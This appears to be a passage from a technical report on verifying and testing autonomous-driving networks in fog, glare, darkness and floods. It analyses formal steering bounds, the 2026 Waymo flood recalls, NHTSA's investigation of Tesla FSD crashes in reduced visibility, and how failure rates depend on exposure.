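On the highway, when the strength was the same along the whole road, no intermediate strength produced a larger average error than full strength. In four of the six arterial cases, the worst strength was well below full strength.

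In two of those four cases, the average error exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths. The clear-trained network's average error in fog was 0.69 times the limit at full strength but 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. Someone who checked only full strength would have certified the network in both conditions.

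Ghalan and colleagues present these as failures between the test cases, but the network had already failed in the driving tests, leaving its lane on every full-strength lap in both conditions. An error at s = 0.41 can't explain why the car left the road at s = 1, so the average must be missing something that matters at full strength. Errors to the left and right may cancel out over a lap even if one of them is enough to take the car out of its lane. A car that drifts also sees the road from positions where nobody captured an image.

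Nobody has driven at the intermediate strengths, so these failures remain predictions. The fog result is also marginal, since choosing T = 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85 would bring it within the limit. The low-sun result is less sensitive to T and would still exceed the limit at T = 1.5 seconds.

In one set of physical tests, a disturbance was worse at medium strength than at the highest strength tested, but this was due to the test equipment. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* describes lidar tests in artificial rain of 20 to 120 millimetres an hour. The lidar detected fewer points on its target at medium to high intensities, but the number partly recovered at 120 because the rain equipment's nozzles and drop sizes changed between settings.

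### When the strength varies along the road

The mixed-trained network drove the arterial road successfully in fog and at night, and no single strength pushed its average error over the limit. Verification still failed because Ghalan and colleagues allowed the strength to differ at each of 133 positions.

Suppose full-strength fog moves the steering 2 degrees to the left at one position and 2 degrees to the right at the next. If both positions are foggy, the average error is zero. If only the first is foggy, the average is 1 degree to the left, which is over the limit of 0.84. By choosing the strengths in this way, Ghalan and colleagues found patterns that raised the average error to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. Because these patterns actually break the limit, a tighter bound would not have changed the verdict. A shorter T could change it, because both patterns would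 be within the limit at 1.5 seconds.

Ten strengths at each of 133 positions make 10¹³³ patterns, far more than anyone could test by driving, and one calculation covers them all. But many are unrealistic because the strength can jump from zero to full between neighbouring positions, which are about 14 metres apart. Fog can be patchy, but darkness rarely comes and goes every 14 metres, except perhaps under bridges or between street lamps. Limiting how fast the strength can change would remove the least realistic patterns, and the mixed-trained network might then pass.

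### From a steering bound to a safe drive

The networks in the study are small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, because larger networks take more computation to verify. Depth also loosens the bounds, which were 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide in deeper networks as in shallower ones with the same number of neurons. Splitting the range into pieces helps, but the number of pieces multiplies with each additional factor. Sixteen pieces are enough for fog alone, while fog, rain, darkness and glare together would take 16⁴ = 65,536 at each position. Ghalan and colleagues verified one disturbance at a time and left combinations to future work, so their results provide little evidence about corner cases.

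A proof also covers only the images in its mathematical family, and a family made by blending a clear image with a foggy one does not match real, thinner fog. If fog with a visibility of 50 metres thins to half its density, an object 10 metres away keeps about 74 percent of its contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps about 22 percent. In an equal blend of the clear image and the original foggy one, they keep about 77 and 52 percent, so the blend is close to real fog near the car but much too clear in the distance.

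Differences between a formula's fog and a simulator's fog can affect the steering. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard fog formula that matched the CARLA simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to CARLA's own fog. They left out rain because its random streaks can't be represented as a range between two fixed images. Rendering several fog densities in CARLA and driving through them would show whether the predicted failures occur.

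The usual alternative is to let every pixel vary independently by a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) argue in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that this ignores how many real effects change the whole image together through a few quantities. A pixel range wide enough to include night would also include many images that no camera could produce.

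Even a correct bound on steering is only indirect evidence of safe driving. The clearest example is the mixed-trained network's certificate for low sun on the arterial. The car stayed in its lane but drifted as far as 2.19 feet off centre, which is the entire allowance. The certificate limits only the error that low sun adds to the network's steering in clear conditions, and on that road the car was already up to 1.30 feet off centre on a clear day.

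Estornell and colleagues aim to narrow this gap by calculating all the positions a car could reach, given the images its camera might capture from each one. If none of those positions is outside the lane, the proof covers the drive itself. However, the calculation has to follow the car's motion as well as the network, and any overestimate at one step widens the range of positions at the next.

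## What failures on public roads show

Road incidents happen in real weather, so evidence from them doesn't depend on how accurately a simulator reproduces fog. But investigators hear about the drives that went wrong and seldom about similar drives that went well. Two US cases from 2026 seem to differ in how rare the conditions were. A Waymo robotaxi drove into a flood on a fairly fast road, which looks like the kind of rare combination Li and colleagues had in mind. Cars using Tesla's driver-assistance software crashed in glare, fog and dust, which are much more common.

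### A flood on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi from Alphabet's company Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood then swept the car into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

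Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on higher-speed roads, they may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that could be impassable. It estimated that all of them had the defect. By Waymo's description, the failure requires both a higher-speed road and a flooded lane, which fits the corner-case account.

This example isn't a perfect fit, because 40 mph roads are common and only the flooding is unusual. The speed limit is also a feature of the road rather than the weather, so a tester who varied only rain and standing water on slow streets might never see the failure.

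On 20 April the car detected the water but responded wrongly, so it would have passed a test of its perception software alone. The steering rule that Li and colleagues used would probably have missed the failure too, because a car that drives straight into a flood steers just as it would on a dry road. Their suggested extension to braking would have flagged the car for slowing down, but it would also have flagged a car that stopped safely at the water's edge, so an oracle for floods needs to specify the right action.

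### Removing floods from the operational design domain

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that restricted where and when its cars could drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional conditions that raised the risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. In this report's terms, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain.

Narrowing the domain can reduce the failure fraction, p, without improving the software. Suppose a domain has 10,000 equally weighted conditions, ten of them critical, so p is 0.001. If the operator bans 100 conditions, including nine of the critical ones, one critical condition remains among 9,900. This lowers p to about 0.0001, but the car would still drive into the water if it met any of the nine banned critical conditions.

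A ban on driving in certain weather also works only if the operator knows about the weather in time. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported, and another empty Waymo car got stuck in a flooded road. Waymo said the water had risen faster than the National Weather Service issued its alerts, according to EVWire. If the operator relies on alerts, a car can be outside its approved domain between the start of a flood and the first warning without anyone knowing.

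The Atlanta incident showed a gap in Waymo's interim restrictions on its cars' operation, but it did not test a fix to how the cars respond to water. According to the recall filing, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* presented the incident as the failure of a software patch, a broader conclusion than the filing supports.

The restrictions were also much larger than the failure region. By 21 May, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since late April. *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026) reports that the company was carrying passengers there again by 17 September. San Antonio therefore lost nearly five months of service because of a flood that may have lasted hours. An operator who doesn't know exactly where the failure region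 ends has to exclude a wide margin around it.

It is less clear whether a final remedy followed. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, required Waymo to describe one in an amended report. Before restarting in San Antonio, Waymo updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust its route, and made its weather alerts respond faster, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). These changes may be most of the repair, but Waymo does not appear to have filed them as the final remedy. Waymo did file a software remedy for a separate recall over freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

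Floods stopped Waymo's cars again on 18 November 2026, this time in San Francisco. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). One car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere in the city.

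These robotaxis may have stopped in front of deep water, as the April car in San Antonio should have, even if they then blocked the street, or they may have repeated its mistake by driving in and losing power. A count of stuck robotaxis includes both cases, so the November floods are weak evidence about whether the software update worked.

Five days later, Waymo paused Bay Area rides before bad weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides. Operators can use forecasts to prepare for weather, but most other hazards, such as a worker carrying a stop sign, can't be forecast.

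### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) controls the car using only cameras, and a human driver must supervise it. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in which a car had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

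On 18 March 2026, with nine crashes under review, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in these crashes did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired its cameras, or it warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

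The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the hazard but responded badly, whereas FSD detected neither the vehicle ahead nor the loss of its own vision. A low sun is also an ordinary condition that many drivers face on the way to work, so this case counts against assuming that critical conditions are always rare.

The nine crashes don't establish that FSD fails in most glare or most fog. Glare varies, and the range of it that blinds a camera may be narrow. A crash also requires something in the car's path and a driver who doesn't step in. Drivers presumably catch many of FSD's errors in poor visibility, so FSD could have failed many more than nine times.

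NHTSA also believes that crashes could have been under-reported during parts of the period. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla began work on an update to its visibility-detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. At least six would probably have happened anyway, even though the update was aimed at a known problem. NHTSA has concerns about both versions of the software.

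The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July with answers due by 12 August. In it, the agency calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common during vehicle operation". It excludes from its definition of reduced visibility any conditions that a car's own equipment can deal with, such as general rain (wipers) and darkness (headlights). The investigation therefore doesn't cover FSD in all bad weather.

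NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in the data that Tesla used to train and test its visibility-detection software. If there are few, the failures would be consistent with a shortage of data, even though drivers may often meet these conditions. The agency also asked for the maximum distance at which FSD detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Measurements at several fog densities would let an engineer estimate how dense fog must be before the system starts to fail.

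The letter also quotes a Tesla post and includes a question about whether it is accurate. Tesla wrote that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". The nine crashes weaken that argument. A fleet that drives so far must encounter low sun and fog constantly, so a lack of encounters can't be the whole explanation for the crashes. Encountering a condition helps only if someone selects the footage, labels it correctly and trains the software to respond.

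### A real car in mud, rain and low sun

An experiment can record the successes that incident reports leave out. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco drove a modified Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. They tested two driving systems. One was a steering network based on DAVE-2, the design behind two of TACTIC's networks. The other was Autoware Mini, which used lidar and separate software for perception and planning.

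The study has more than 740 test executions, but most of them did not involve driving:

- 298 applied disturbances such as snow, blur or missing lidar points to recorded data.
- 298 replayed recordings on the car's computers to check whether each disturbance could run fast enough.
- 119 added disturbances to the live sensor data while the car drove itself.
- 30 compared two versions of the steering network on the road, mostly under real adverse conditions.

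For the last group, Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the steering network on its original images plus artificially disturbed copies. They then drove the original and retrained versions three times each in every condition:

| Condition | Original network finished | Retrained network finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
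| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network failed in 11 of its 12 drives under adverse conditions. Wet roads, raindrops and low sun are common in most places, so the conditions that made this network fail were not rare. The network retrained with artificial disturbances had no failures, although those disturbances didn't closely resemble real weather. This supports the idea that the failure region can be large until developers shrink it by repairing the network.

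However, 12 drives is a small sample. If the drives were independent, the retrained network's failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Both versions were also trained on the street where Lambertenghi and colleagues tested them, though they were trained in autumn and tested in winter.

### Recorded images against real drives

Tests on recorded images only moderately predicted failures on the road. For the steering network, the rank correlation between the error on recorded images and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. The steering network's five worst combinations of disturbance and severity on recorded images were all different from its five worst on the road.

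That last result is probably less damaging than it sounds. Each combination seems to have had only one drive on the road, so its failure rate was either 0 or 100 percent. Dozens of combinations tied for worst, which makes any list of five partly arbitrary. The four disturbances with the largest average errors on recorded images all made the car fail at high severity.

The tests on recorded images were much less reliable for milder disturbances. Artificial raindrops caused more than twice the average steering error of image compression, yet the car completed its route with the raindrops at full strength and failed at the three highest levels of compression. With another filter, the average error was very small, but the car hit an obstacle after completing 96 percent of the route. Small steering errors can build up over a drive, or one can occur at a bend where the car has no room to deviate.

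This is a problem for TACTIC's fitness function, which also relies on the average steering change in still images. A search guided by such a score may find the worst weather but can miss milder weather in which the car would leave the road.

Tests with artificial and real weather also gave different results. The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity but failed all three drives with real ones, covering between 35 and 61 percent of the route. The drives with real raindrops used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference. The results for sun glare were closer. Artificial glare caused failures at the three highest severities, and real glare caused a collision on every drive.

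The lidar system's failures show that a high perception score doesn't guarantee safe driving. In a simplified simulation of rain, its software kept on average about 91 percent of the detections it made in clear conditions, yet the car failed at all three severities. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles briefly disappear from its detections and reappear, and they suggest that even a short gap can cause a collision. Zhang and colleagues expected tracking software to make up for a detection missed in a single frame, but evidently not every design can be relied on to do this.

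These results don't show what fraction of conditions cause failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues began with the highest severity and tried milder ones only after a failure, which saves driving time but leaves many conditions untested. They also could not drive the steering network through artificial fog, because their fog program took about 288 milliseconds per image and the car needed each image within 33 milliseconds.

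### Rare on the road or small in the condition space

The two incidents show that it matters which of the three meanings of "small fraction" a tester uses, because a condition that is rare on the road can still cover a large part of a simulator's range of settings.

Take a simulator with a scale for standing water from 0 to 100 and speed limits from 20 to 60 miles an hour. Suppose a car fails when the water is above 70 and the limit is at least 40. If every setting counts equally, the failure region fills

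0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15,

or 15 percent of the space, and a random tester would find it in about seven tests. Now suppose a city's faster roads flood for three hours a year. Those hours are about 0.03 percent of the year, and most cars on the road at the time will be somewhere dry. A fleet could drive there for months before finding a failure that a simulator would reveal in an afternoon, provided the tester had thought to include deep water.

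Low sun, by contrast, can be more common on the road than in a simulator. If the camera in the earlier glare example failed whenever the sun was low and almost straight ahead, whether or not the road was wet and the sky clear, the failure condition would cover about half a percent of CARLA's settings, and random testing would find it about once in 200 tests. A commuter who drives for an hour a day and faces such a sun for ten minutes on a third of those days would spend more than 5 percent of driving time in that condition.

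Tesla's crashes and Waymo's flood are mainly evidence about how often cars encounter the conditions that make them fail. If the conjecture is about how much of the space of possible settings causes failure, the crashes don't refute it and the flood doesn't confirm it.

### One storm reaches the whole fleet

Bad weather also exposes many cars at once. The Atlanta storm of 20 May stranded several Waymo cars, though the company said only one needed recovery and "a handful" were temporarily held up. Several Waymo cars also got stuck in San Francisco in November. Cars in the same city run the same software and drive in the same rain, so when one fails, others are more likely to fail that day.

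An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. Imagine 1,000 robotaxis, each with an average chance of one in 10,000 of failing on a given day. The fleet then has about 37 failures a year. If the failures were independent, a day with five or more would come about once in 36,000 years. If they all happened during two storms a year, about 18 cars would fail in each storm. The yearly total is the same, but 18 stranded cars in one afternoon can block streets that ambulances need, and the company may not have enough staff to recover them all.

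Shared weather also makes a good record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the fleet gets through 20 storms without a failure, which may amount to 20,000 car-days of driving. If each car-day were an independent trial, the failure rate would be below about 0.015 percent per car per day, with 95 percent confidence. But if the cars in a storm tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 20 trials. At the same confidence level, the chance that the next storm causes failures could then be as high as 14 percent.

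The same connection helps an operator respond. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes each car as a mobile weather station that shares its data with the rest of the fleet in the city. One car that detects a flood could in principle keep hundreds of others away from it. This works best when the first car recognises the danger and stops, and less well when water rises across many streets at once.

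### Incident counts without exposure

Neither case provides the number needed to calculate a failure rate. For a given condition, the rate is

failures in the condition / miles driven in the condition.

Incident reports usually provide only part of the numerator of a failure rate and none of the denominator. Dividing Tesla's nine crashes by the 3.2 million vehicles gives about one crash per 356,000 vehicles, but that figure is of little use because some owners may never turn FSD on and others may use it every day in a foggy valley.

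The number of crashes in reduced visibility doesn't show whether a system is more likely to crash in those conditions unless we also know how many miles it drove in them. Suppose a system drove a billion miles and had 99 crashes, nine of them in reduced visibility. If 1 percent of the miles were in reduced visibility, the crash rate there was 0.9 per million miles, about ten times the rate in clear conditions. If 10 percent were, the rate was 0.09 per million miles, slightly below the rate in clear conditions.

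In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather. Those figures would give an overall crash rate for FSD, but not its crash rate in glare or fog. To work that out, Tesla would need to match trips to weather records or use the cars' own images. Weather records alone would not show whether the sun was directly ahead.

Under-reporting makes the comparison less accurate if it depends on the weather. If Tesla missed half of all crashes in every kind of weather, both rates would be too low by the same factor and their ratio would not change. If it was more likely to miss crashes in fog, or recorded some fog crashes as happening in clear air, fog would look safer than it is.

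Even mileage broken down by weather wouldn't show how often Waymo's cars fail in deep water on faster roads. If they had met such water only once before the recall, and failed, their true failure rate could be 100 percent or 10 percent. If they had already met it 100 times without failing, the rate would be about 1 percent. Waymo could narrow this down by searching its driving logs for every flooded lane its cars detected and counting how often they stopped.
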